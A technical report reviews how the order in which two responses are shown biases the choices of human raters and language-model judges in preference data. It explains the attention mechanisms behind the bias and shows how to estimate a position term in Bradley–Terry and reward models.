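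Randomizing the order kept a preference for one slot from favouring any model. But it doesn't separate the programmer's judgment from the effort of choosing, because each slot always had the same key. Shift+Tab takes more effort than Tab, and Tab also accepts suggestions in ordinary completion tools, so a programmer could press it from habit without comparing the completions.

Chi and colleagues found that programmers took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one, and concluded that choosing the top one was not automatic. Six seconds is enough to read a short completion, but programmers may not have read both.

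They also found that people took longer to accept the bottom completion when the two completions were more alike, as one would expect if people were comparing them. There was no such trend for the top completion. Both results are consistent with programmers reading the top completion first, accepting it if it is good enough, and looking at the bottom one only if it isn't. The hurried rater described at the start of the report behaves the same way, except that programmers can also reject both completions.

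Some programmers clearly did respond to the quality of the bottom completion. Arena, the site that hosts the leaderboard, published an earlier analysis in which the top completion won 82% of votes. It gives separate acceptance rates for two of the models:

| Model | Accepted when on top | Accepted when at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% |
| Gemini Flash | 85% | 12.8% |

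The models differ by 1.7 points in the top slot and 10.6 in the bottom slot, or 0.14 and 0.73 in log-odds. If b were constant and the two models faced similar opponents, the log-odds difference would be about the same in both slots. Many programmers seem to have taken the top completion by default and chosen the bottom one only when it was noticeably better. If they had all pressed Tab by reflex, the models would have done equally well in the bottom slot.

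To measure the effect of the keys, the extension could make Tab accept the bottom completion for a random half of users, just as slots and letters can be varied separately. The extension's editing feature could provide another comparison, since it shows two proposed edits in left and right panels, also in random order. Arena's report on that feature ranks six models from about 3,000 votes but doesn't give the share of votes each panel won.

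Programmers may also expect the top suggestion to be the best. For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched and interviewed 20 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which can list up to ten suggestions in a separate pane. They noticed a belief, for which they cite one participant, that Copilot ranked its suggestions and that the top one must be closest to what the programmer wanted. Another participant described doing "a deep dive on the first one" and tended to skim the rest.

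Barke and colleagues call this anchoring. Two participants are too few to estimate how common it is, and a list of ten suggestions differs from a pair. Still, favouring the top suggestion is reasonable for someone who believes that the order reflects quality. When the order is random, that belief is false, and a project can correct it with one sentence in the instructions.

### How large the effect could be

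These results are easier to compare as the average change that the slot makes to a response's chance of winning.

| Study | Control over the slot | Reported result | Change in the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer2-Preference) | No known random assignment | Second slot won 53.3% of decided tasks | 6.5 points towards the second slot, if position explains the whole lean |
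| *PARIKSHA* | Balanced order, about 1,970 swap pairs | Same verdict in over 90% of swap pairs | Less than 10 points in either direction |
| Koo and colleagues | 750 swap pairs | 20% of pairs reversed in the more common direction | Between 0 and 20 points |
| Chi and colleagues | Random order, no swap pairs | Top slot won 86% of votes | 72 points towards the top slot, including the effect of the keys |

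For two equally good responses, a 10-point change corresponds to a b of 0.2 and a 20-point change to a b of 0.4. The swap studies don't rule out a b of zero. They also don't rule out values larger than 0.4, because many of their pairs may have had a clear winner.

Even with a b of 0.2, a model shown first in 80% of comparisons with an equally good model would win 53% of them, enough to mislead someone choosing between two similar versions of a model.

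Order effects should be easier to see in pairs that differ in only one respect, because presentation order can affect the choice more. In *LLMAdBench*, people compared versions of the same answer with the same advertisement in different places. They made 1,548 comparisons with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and 1,548 without the label, all in random order. The model that *LLMAdBench* fits to these choices includes a term for presentation order, which serves the same purpose as b, so that a preference for Version A or Version B doesn't distort the estimate of where people want the advertisement.

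### From a fixed to a random order

Position can also affect ratings of individual responses. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers to judge how well language models had done tasks from the workers' own occupations. Each worker read five responses to the same task and rated them from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the response without edits. The workers scored each response rather than choosing between pairs, although one could derive pairwise preferences by comparing the scores.

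The researchers used a fixed display order until early February 2026 and a random one after that, collecting 12,640 ratings in fixed order and 48,205 in random order. They mainly wanted to know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person, the log-odds of an acceptable response fell by 0.361 in the fixed-order data and 0.243 in the random-order data, a difference of about three standard errors.

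The difference in acceptance rates is modest. For a task of the median length, 2.75 hours, the fitted rates are 59% with the fixed order and 61% with the random order. For a 24-hour task, they are 51% and 55%.

However, display order may not be the cause. The two sets of ratings come from different periods, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to a fixed or random order. The participants and tasks could also have differed. Randomly assigning participants to the two kinds of order during the same weeks would have avoided this problem.

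Mertens and colleagues also estimated how ratings varied with position and used the result to adjust the fixed-order ratings. This moved the slope for all the data only from −0.269 to −0.263, which supports their view that the fixed order did not affect their main conclusion. About four-fifths of the ratings were already in random order. Mertens and colleagues don't report the position coefficients, so a reader can't tell whether people gave higher scores to the first response or the fifth. The random-order ratings could be used to find out.

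### Order across a session

Raters often answer several questions about each item, and the order of those questions can change the answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this with 917 people who labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. A tweet could receive both labels. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and, for each layout, collected three annotations per tweet on the same 3,000 tweets.

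| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Because people were randomly assigned to layouts, the layout probably caused these differences. When people went through all their tweets once for each question, they applied each label more often if its question came first, by 1.7 points for hate speech and 4.6 points for offensive language. When they answered both questions before moving to the next tweet, asking about hate speech first raised the share of tweets labeled hate speech by 1.4 points and barely changed the share labeled offensive. Layout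 mattered more than question order, with the share labeled hate speech varying by 6.7 points across the five layouts.

The size of the order effect also differs between experiments. Kern and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jacob Beck and others in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. That 7.3-point gap is about five times the gap in the newer experiment's two-screen layouts.

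These experiments didn't involve choosing between responses, but preference projects also ask several questions in a row. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing a winner. In *LLMAdBench*, overall preference comes last in a list of six questions. Thinking about verbosity just before choosing could make people give it more weight. Swapping the two responses would not reveal this, because the earlier questions would still draw attention to the same qualities. A project could test for it by asking a random half of its raters for their overall preference first.

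Drift, a gradual change in how people judge as a session goes on, is harder to establish. Kern and colleagues found one possible sign of it when they trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers predicted offensive-language labels less well when people had already labeled all their tweets for hate speech than when they began with offensive language. The researchers suggest that fatigue could have made the later labels less reliable. But they found no corresponding drop for hate speech when it came second, so the evidence for fatigue is weak.

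To look for drift in pairwise data, a team could show each rater the comparisons in a different random sequence, record when each comparison appeared, and check whether the first slot's share of wins changes between early and late in the session. If this share rose from 50% to 60% among equally good responses, b would have grown from 0 to about 0.4. Because some raters leave early, the team should compare early and late choices by the same people. Detecting a change in what raters value would need a different check, such as showing the same pairs early to some raters and late to others, with the slots balanced in both groups.

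## Position effects in language-model judges

Researchers have run many more swap tests on language-model judges than on people. The order of the responses barely affects some judges. For others, the slot changes a response's chance of winning by 50 percentage points or more, compared with at most 20 in the human swap studies. The favoured slot can also change with the task or the prompt's layout.

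### The first swap tests

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 leaned towards the first position in 75.0% of pairs and never towards the second.

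*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite preference in ChatGPT, which favoured the second answer. The paper compared answers by two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, to 80 questions. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favoured the first answer, and with it as the judge Vicuna won 51.3% of comparisons when first and 23.8% when second. The prompt told both judges not to let the order affect their judgment.

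The effect also depended on the opponent. Against Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, GPT-4 judged Vicuna the winner in 92.5% of comparisons whether its answer came first or second, and swapping the order changed only 4 of 80 verdicts. Swapping the order still changed 42 of 80 verdicts when ChatGPT was the judge.

### Task and quality gap

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges in over 150,000 evaluations. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a software-development benchmark, they compared the work of ten models with a human's.

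Chance alone does not explain the reversals. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdict changed with the order in 18% of pairs, while two identical calls disagreed only about 6% of the time, based on a repetition stability of 0.97 over three calls. Across the judges, position consistency ranged from 0.57 to 0.82 on MT-Bench. On DevBench it ranged from 0.23 to 0.89, excluding a Gemini model that failed to return a usable verdict in 96% of cases.

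The favoured slot also changed between benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no average lean on MT-Bench but favoured the second slot on DevBench, with a preference fairness of 0.22. Gemini 1.0 Pro favoured the second slot on MT-Bench (0.30) and leaned slightly towards the first on DevBench (−0.05). Shi and colleagues attribute such changes to the task, but they allowed ties only on DevBench, and allowing ties can also change which slot a judge favours.

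Brocai and Becker (2026) provide further evidence in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that the task matters. They gave six small judges pairs of texts that people had already rated: 200 reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays with scores from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the same text won in both orders, for the quarter of pairs with the closest human ratings and the quarter with the widest gap. It also shows the share of reversals that favoured the first slot.

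| Judge | Passages, close pairs | Passages, far pairs | Passages, reversals for first slot | Essays, close pairs | Essays, far pairs | Essays, reversals for first slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 61% | 74% | 85% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 94% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 77% | 94% | 2% |
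| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 19% | 53% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 78% | 95% | 86% |

Four of the six judges favoured the first slot for the passages and the second slot for the essays. A team that measured GPT-5.4-mini's position bias on one task and used that measurement to correct its judgments on the other would make the bias worse.

Every judge was also more consistent when the human ratings were far apart. Shi and colleagues had already found a strong relationship between consistency and the quality gap, but part of it follows automatically from how they measure the gap. They use the distance of a model's win rate against the baseline from 50%, counting each reversed pair as half a win. If a judge reverses 40% of a model's pairs, this gap can't exceed 30 points, however good or bad the model is. Brocai and Becker avoid this problem by using human ratings to measure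 the gap.

Average answer length had little to do with position effects in Shi and colleagues' regressions. It helped slightly to predict which slot a judge favoured, but not how consistent the judge was.

Brocai and Becker argue that reversals on close pairs do little harm if the aim is to rank many texts. In an extreme case, Gemma-3-4B picked the first passage in both orders for 78% of pairs, yet the ranking built from its verdicts correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. The errors average out because each text appears in many comparisons and in both positions. A preference dataset may contain only one comparison of a given pair of responses, in one order, so the error cannot average out within that pair.

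### Length, layout and ties in judging summaries

Besides position, Zarei and colleagues examined how length and ties affected their four judges. Four language models summarized each of the 200 Guardian articles.

The researchers began with length. In the models' first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The researchers then set a target of 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words in each draft and, if the count was more than 10% off the target, told the model by how much and asked for a rewrite. All but 4 of the 800 summaries eventually reached the permitted range. After the rewrites, the longer summary won about 57% of the time, and the average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

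The rewriting changed the content of the summaries as well as their length, so the judges may not have been rewarding padding alone. One of the summarizers, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote first drafts with a median length of only 23% of the target. Such short drafts probably left out important facts, and a careful human reader might also have preferred the longer summary.

The researchers had the judges compare summaries of nearly equal length, showing each pair in both orders. They did this once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them. The judges' choice changed with the order in 24% to 53% of pairs. The table also gives the average effect of the first slot in percentage points (reversals favoring the first slot minus those favoring the second).

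| Judge | Reversals, article first | Effect of first slot, article first | Reversals, article last | Effect of first slot, article last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | +51.3 | 32.7% | −18.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | −6.7 | 45.9% | −25.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | +3.8 | 48.6% | −31.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | +13.3 | 23.7% | −1.0 |

Zarei and colleagues point out that the judge favours the summary next to the article in seven of the eight settings. This is the first summary when the article comes first and the second when it comes last. The exception is GPT-4o-mini with the article first, because that model favours the second summary in both layouts. For GPT-OSS-120b with the article last, the difference is small enough to be chance.

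The direction of the position effect varied, but moving the article from the end of the prompt to the beginning helped the first summary for all four judges, including GPT-4o-mini, by between 14 and 70 points. Primacy and recency are therefore not fixed traits of these judges, and anyone who edits the prompt needs to measure the position effect again.

The researchers then tried to reduce the effect by letting judges answer "Equal", but on its own this often made the judges less consistent. Reversals fell in seven of the eight settings, but many pairs became ties in one order only, so total disagreement between the orders rose in six. DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie in only one of its 2,400 pairs, yet merely mentioning the option changed its choices between the two summaries, and with the article first its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini switched from favoring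 the second slot to favoring the first, whose share of all its verdicts rose from 37.2% to 59.5%.

The judge was more consistent across the two orders when it wrote an analysis first and could declare a tie. It first wrote a short analysis of each summary by itself, covering consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency, without naming a winner. It then compared the summaries on each criterion, with "Equal" as an option. Total disagreement between the orders was 44% to 65% lower than when the judge used the same four criteria without the written analysis or the tie option.

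Judging by criterion without these additions was often less consistent than asking for one overall verdict. For GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement was 28.0% for forced overall verdicts, 73.8% for forced verdicts by criterion, and 36.0% after both additions. The full procedure therefore made this judge less consistent than the simple overall question did. In the other seven settings, it lowered disagreement relative to that question, although verdicts on fluency and on overall quality aren't strictly comparable.

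Much of the improvement also came from ties. With both additions, the judges called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner twice in only 9% to 29%. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, it picked the same slot twice 42% to 51% of the time, about as often as it would by choosing at random. For GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, the range was 7% to 21%.

The study has no human verdicts on the summaries, so it can't show whether the ties were correct. A team that wants training labels gets fewer usable preferences from the procedure, and how reliable they are depends on the judge.

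### How much current judges differ

In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from 50%. The distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger and newer judges were not reliably closer to 50%. For example, the distance for GPT-5.4-mini was 1.3 points, smaller than for GPT-5.4.

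The researchers expected GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to stay below 5 points because these models can reason at length before answering. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8. But the researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable, so the result is weak evidence of how these models behave when they reason first.

Harder comparisons made most judges less consistent. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct labels. Among the 16 judges that took the swap test on both benchmarks, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead fell by about two-fifths. Both agreed with more than 95% of JudgeBench's labels, so items that are hard for most judges may have had an obvious winner for them.

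A single judge's consistency can vary widely from one test to the next. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) introduced *LongJudgeBench*, a benchmark that includes long pieces of writing. GPT-4o-mini was particularly inconsistent on WP-Bench, one of its datasets.

| Material judged by GPT-4o-mini | Verdicts that changed with the order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 12.7% | Norman and colleagues |
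| News summaries, article first | 28.0% | Zarei and colleagues |
| JudgeBench | 38.0% | Norman and colleagues |
| News summaries, article last | 45.9% | Zarei and colleagues |
| WP-Bench | 78.7% | *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* |

The prompts and the treatment of ties differ between these studies, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the material. It does show that a model can be far less consistent in another use than it is on MT-Bench. For example, a project that relied on the 12.7% figure when using GPT-4o-mini to label long stories for training would overestimate the consistency of its labels.

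Small changes to the material can also affect swap error. In *LLMAdBench*, the judges' swap error averaged 28.9% when a label disclosed the advertisement and 33.9% without disclosure. Even the most consistent judge averaged 24.4%.

Models from the summer of 2026 still vary widely in how much order affects their choices. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four of them which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Yazan gave each model 496 pairs of qualities in both orders, under eight wordings of the question. Swapping the order changed the winner in 18.8% of decided pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra, 19.8% for Gemma4-31B, 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 46.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5.

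The percentages show that recent models can still choose by position. They do not predict how often these models would reverse a verdict on two responses, because the models were choosing between phrases about themselves, with reasoning switched off and no right answer. On Yazan's scale, which runs from 0 for no position bias to 1 for always choosing the same slot, Claude-Sonnet-5 scored 0.45. This is close to its reversal rate, which suggests that nearly all of its reversals favored the same slot. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.07, so its reversals largely offset each other.

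Position effects can change between runs of the same model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed older models' choices between descriptions of products, films and scientific papers. Position decided a median of 40% of items across 27 runs. GPT-3.5 picked the first description 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another, though both runs took place on the same day and used the same film summaries. An estimate of b is therefore specific to a particular judge, task, prompt and period, so *BayesJudge* fits a separate position parameter for each judge.

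### Attention and position encoding

Part of the explanation is in how language models process text. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these judges, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, every token gathers information from others. The weight that token m gives to token n is proportional to

exp(q_m · k_n / √d),

where the network computes the vectors q_m and k_n from the two tokens, and d is the number of entries in each vector.

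Order affects this calculation in two ways. The first is causal attention, which sets the weight to zero whenever n comes after m, so no token can draw on later text. The model therefore processes whichever response comes first without any information from the other, but can use both when it processes the later one.

The other is position encoding, which gives the model each token's position. The most common kind, rotary position encoding, rotates the vectors q_m and k_n by angles that grow with their positions in the text. The dot product of the two vectors then depends on the distance between the tokens and tends to shrink as that distance grows.

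*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that causal attention and rotary position encoding are the only parts of a transformer whose results depend on where a passage stands. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through the list. They compared the normal model with a version in which the documents could not attend to each other. Causal attention generally favoured content near the start of the list, while rotary encoding favoured content near the end, closer to where the model writes its answer. The net effect depends on which of the two is stronger.

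They then removed input order from every step of the calculation, so swapping the responses a judge compares cannot change its output. In their method, the documents (or, for a judge, the responses) can attend to each other in both directions. The model measures each one's relevance without using position, then assigns the nearest position to the most relevant. The method raised judges' accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions by 8 to 10 percentage points, so order had been causing mistakes on at least those questions.

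This requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with judges available only through a company's interface. In the researchers' example, the labels "Response A" and "Response B" also move with the responses, so a preference for the letter A would remain.

The mechanism shows how order can affect a verdict but does not predict which position a particular judge will favour. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six models score single texts by choosing from a list of five described scores, which they rotated so that every score appeared equally often in every position. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B chose the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. All six models are transformers, so training or finer details of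 design must influence which position a model favours. Zheng and colleagues suspected training data as a cause in 2023 but did not test it.

The results on news summaries are also a problem for the simplest account, in which a judge favours whatever it read last. The second summary comes later in both layouts, but three of the four judges favoured the first when the article came before the summaries. Distance could still matter if it is measured from each summary to the article, because rotary encoding tends to weaken links between distant passages. That would fit the shift that all four judges showed when the article moved, but it is only a conjecture because Zarei and colleagues did not examine the models' internals.

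### Names and letters

A judge may also favour the name attached to a slot. Zheng and colleagues tested this by renaming the two assistants in their prompt. Before the renaming, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of pairs and the second in none. Afterwards, it favoured the first in 11.2% and the second in 28.7%. They concluded that it preferred the name "Assistant A". GPT-4 hardly changed, favouring the first answer in 30.0% of pairs before the renaming and 28.7% after, and the second in 5.0% both times.

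Names therefore accounted for much of the effect in one judge and very little in another. The rotated score lists are further evidence that position matters independently of the label, because each score appeared in every position.

### Position in close comparisons

Many researchers think judges fall back on position when they can't tell which response is better. The higher consistency on pairs with a large quality gap fits this idea, as does Shi and colleagues' finding that position effects were more common on comparisons where the 15 judges disagreed.

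But a constant bias towards one slot would produce the same pattern. Suppose a judge sees response i first and picks it over response j whenever r_i − r_j + b is positive, where r is a response's score and b = 0.6 is the bias towards the first slot. The bias is the same in every comparison, but swapping the order changes the winner only when the two scores differ by less than 0.6.

The judge's probabilities could separate the two explanations, which verdicts alone can't do. With a constant push, swapping the responses changes the log-odds by 2b = 1.2 even when one response is clearly better, whereas with a pure fallback the log-odds for such a pair would stay the same.

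Zarei and colleagues checked whether reversals occurred on the most similar summaries, and found that reversed pairs were hardly more similar than consistent ones. They measured similarity in meaning with text embeddings, which represent each text as a vector. A cosine near 1 between two vectors means the texts are very alike. The average cosine was 0.876 for reversed pairs and 0.868 for consistent ones. On a second measure, which compares who did what to whom in each summary, the scores were 0.375 and 0.371.

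The researchers still favour the fallback explanation. They think the length limit left the summaries so close in quality that position could decide almost any pair. That is possible, but the similarity result is then weak evidence for a fallback, because the explanation would also have fit a larger difference.

Similar wording is also a poor measure of similar quality. Two summaries can be almost identical except for one serious error, or cover different facts and be equally useful. This may be why human ratings separate consistent pairs from reversed ones much better than text similarity does.

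Judges seem to handle near-identical texts well when they can call a tie. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always called a tie when two answers were identical. In the news study, pairs that a judge called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, versus 0.865 for pairs where it named a winner both times. This difference is more than three times the difference between reversed and consistent pairs.

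The results by criterion show the same pattern. With the written analysis and the tie option, median disagreement between the orders was 42.7% for informativeness, 15.3% for consistency with the article, 10.3% for coherence and 4.0% for fluency. Most judges rated the summaries equally fluent in both orders, but they had to compare different sets of facts to decide which summary was more informative. With the article last, GPT-5-mini reversed 20.3% of its verdicts on informativeness and none on fluency.

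Position may therefore matter most when two responses clearly differ but the judge has no settled way to weigh the differences. Preference data contain many such pairs, such as those where one answer is more thorough and the other is easier to follow.

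## Estimating position as a term in the preference model

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders stops position from favouring either response, but the average still depends on how strong the position effect was. A preference model with a term for position can estimate that effect separately from the preference between the responses. It can do this even if no pair appeared in both orders, depending on which items were compared with each other.

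### The first slot as home advantage

In taste tests, people may prefer a sample because they tried it first. In 1977, the statisticians Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for this. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, write their model as

P(i beats j when i comes first) = γπ_i / (γπ_i + π_j).

Here π_i is the strength of item i, and γ, like home advantage in sport, multiplies the strength of whichever item comes first. With γ = 1 the order has no effect, and with γ = 2 the first of two equally good items wins two times in three.

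This is the model with a position term from the start of the report, with r_i = log π_i and b = log γ. Papers scale the position term differently, so their estimates need converting before they can be compared. For example, β in *BayesJudge* is half of b.

Butler and Whelan point out that, at the best-fitting values, the model predicts the observed number of wins for every item and for the first slot as a whole. If the first slot won 5,550 of 10,000 comparisons, the fitted b is the value at which the model also predicts 5,550, given the gaps between the items. The fitted b therefore doesn't understate the effect when many pairs have a clear winner, as the raw share of wins does.

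### One pair in both orders

Suppose a judge chooses response i 91.7% of the time when i comes first and 16.8% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.4 and −1.6, so

r_i − r_j + b = 2.4
r_i − r_j − b = −1.6.

Half the sum gives r_i − r_j = 0.4, and half the difference gives b = 2. Without the position effect, the judge would choose i in σ(0.4) = 59.9% of cases.

Averaging the two rates gives only 54.2%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.17, less than half the true one. With a b this large, the slot alone nearly settles many verdicts, and a difference in quality can move the probabilities only a little. For a small gap Δ = r_i − r_j, the two rates are approximately

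σ(Δ + b) ≈ σ(b) + Δ·σ(b)(1 − σ(b))
σ(Δ − b) ≈ 1 − σ(b) + Δ·σ(b)(1 − σ(b)).

Their average is ½ + Δ·σ(b)(1 − σ(b)). Near one half, log-odds change four times as fast as probabilities, so

apparent gap ≈ 4σ(b)(1 − σ(b)) × true gap.

The factor is 0.99 for b = 0.2, 0.92 for b = 0.6 and 0.42 for b = 2. Averaging therefore barely shrinks small gaps when b is around 0.2, but it more than halves them for a judge as biased as this one.

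Larger gaps shrink proportionally less, which distorts the spacing between items. With b = 2, a true gap of 2 appears as 1.05 and a true gap of 4 as 2.74. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, the averaged results put A ahead of C by 2.74, but the two steps add up to only 2.10. No set of scores fits all three numbers. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that this happens for almost any scores when b is not zero and the comparisons include a triangle.

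They also prove that if the model holds, the averaged rate is above 50% exactly when r_i is greater than r_j, so averaging never changes which response is ahead. A team can therefore average the rates if it only needs the winner of each pair, but should average the log-odds if it needs the margin.

One verdict in each order isn't enough to estimate the choice rates that log-odds require. If i wins both times, the best-fitting gap is infinite. If the same slot wins both times, the best-fitting gap is zero and b is infinite. Even 100 calls in each order would leave a standard error of 0.23 on the gap of 0.4 in this example. Unless a judge reports probabilities, most of the information about b has to come from combining many pairs.

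### Estimating b from reversals

With enough swap pairs, the reversals alone are sufficient to estimate b. If the two verdicts are independent, the ratio of first-slot to second-slot reversals is the odds of choosing i when it comes first divided by the odds when it comes second:

first-slot reversals / second-slot reversals = e^(Δ + b) / e^(Δ − b) = e^(2b).

The quality gap Δ cancels. Close pairs reverse more often than lopsided ones, but the two kinds of reversal occur in the same ratio, so an analyst can add up the counts from all pairs. For the earlier example of 150 first-slot and 40 second-slot reversals,

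b = ½ ln(150/40) ≈ 0.66,

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.84. Treating every pair as evenly matched and using only the first slot's share of wins would give a b of 0.22.

The calculation requires the gap to be the same in both orders, so the same rater should judge both. Two raters with different tastes have different gaps, which don't cancel. The calculation also requires independent verdicts. Raters commonly violate this by recognizing some pairs and repeating their earlier choice, but this does no harm because it makes both kinds of reversal rarer in the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change.

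The most doubtful requirement is that b is the same for every pair. Like the sign test, this estimate can miss position effects that point in opposite directions.

An ordinary regression can also go wrong if the analyst gives each swap pair its own gap parameter. The best-fitting gap is zero for every reversed pair, so the fitted b satisfies σ(b) = 150/190, which gives b = 1.32. This is double the correct value, which satisfies σ(2b) = 150/190.

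*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) analyses a milder form of this problem, with many items and only a few comparisons of each pair. The estimated order effect approaches the true value as the number of items grows, but its error isn't centred on zero, so the usual confidence intervals are inaccurate. Yan provides a correction for this bias, which doesn't affect the estimated item scores.

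### Which comparisons identify b

One can also estimate b from data other than swap pairs. Cai and colleagues give a general condition for doing so as part of DIAL, a method that estimates the position effects of several language-model judges and then uses human labels to bring the judges' combined ranking closer to people's. DIAL ranks whole models, each of which answers many prompts, so each model takes part in many comparisons.

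Their condition concerns closed loops of comparisons, in which each step from the item shown first to the item shown second counts as +1 and each step in the other direction counts as −1. The data determine both b and the scores if the comparisons connect all the items and at least one loop has a nonzero total. A swap pair is a two-step loop with a total of 2.

Suppose a team compares three models, X, Y and Z, showing each pair in one order only. X comes before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. The log-odds that the model shown first wins are

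r_X − r_Y + b
r_Y − r_Z + b
r_Z − r_X + b.

The scores cancel in the sum, leaving 3b. If the model shown first wins 64.6% of the time in each pair, all three log-odds are 0.6, so b = 0.6 and the models are equally good. The same design produced apparently circular preferences earlier in the report, and once the preference model includes b, those preferences are evidence of a position effect.

Any other choice of orders would also identify b, because three steps of +1 or −1 can't add up to zero, but some choices give a less precise estimate. For example, if X comes before both other models and Y comes before Z, the total is 1 instead of 3, and with evenly matched models the standard error of b is three times as large.

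Yan simulated a larger version of that design, comparing each pair once and always presenting the item earlier in a list first. The largest error in the plain Bradley–Terry scores grew quickly as the order effect increased, and adding more items didn't reduce it. When the model included a term for order, the error hardly depended on the size of the effect.

Suppose the team compares three new models with three old ones and always shows the new model first. Every comparison has log-odds r_new − r_old + b. Adding 0.6 to the scores of all the new models and subtracting 0.6 from b leaves every prediction unchanged, so the team can't use more labels of the same kind to separate the new models' quality from the advantage of being shown first. Every loop of comparisons alternates between new and old models, so b cancels around the loop. The team could solve this by reversing the order for some comparisons,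 or by comparing two of the new models with each other.

Estimating the position effect from a triangle without swaps assumes that preferences follow from a single score per item. If X really beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, perhaps because each is stronger on a different quality, the fit would show a position effect that doesn't exist. A swap pair avoids this problem because both judgments compare the same two responses. Neither design can identify a separate effect of length, because each response's length is fixed and its score can absorb the effect.

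### An intercept in a reward model

In most preference datasets, unlike in a tournament between models, each prompt has its own two responses, which are compared only with each other. The comparisons therefore form no loops unless the team collected swap pairs. Without such pairs, if every response had its own free score, the scores could absorb the position term b completely.

A reward model is more constrained because it calculates each score from the text, using the same network for every prompt. A pointwise reward model also has no information about slots, so it can't add a bonus for being first. These constraints make it possible to estimate b even if each pair is labeled in only one order, provided the order is random.

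The log-odds that the first response wins are

r(first response) − r(second response) + b,

so b is the intercept of a logistic regression. For data in chosen/rejected form, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + s·b),

where s is +1 if the chosen response was in the first slot and −1 if it was in the second. The team trains b together with the network. This takes one additional parameter and one additional column in the data file.

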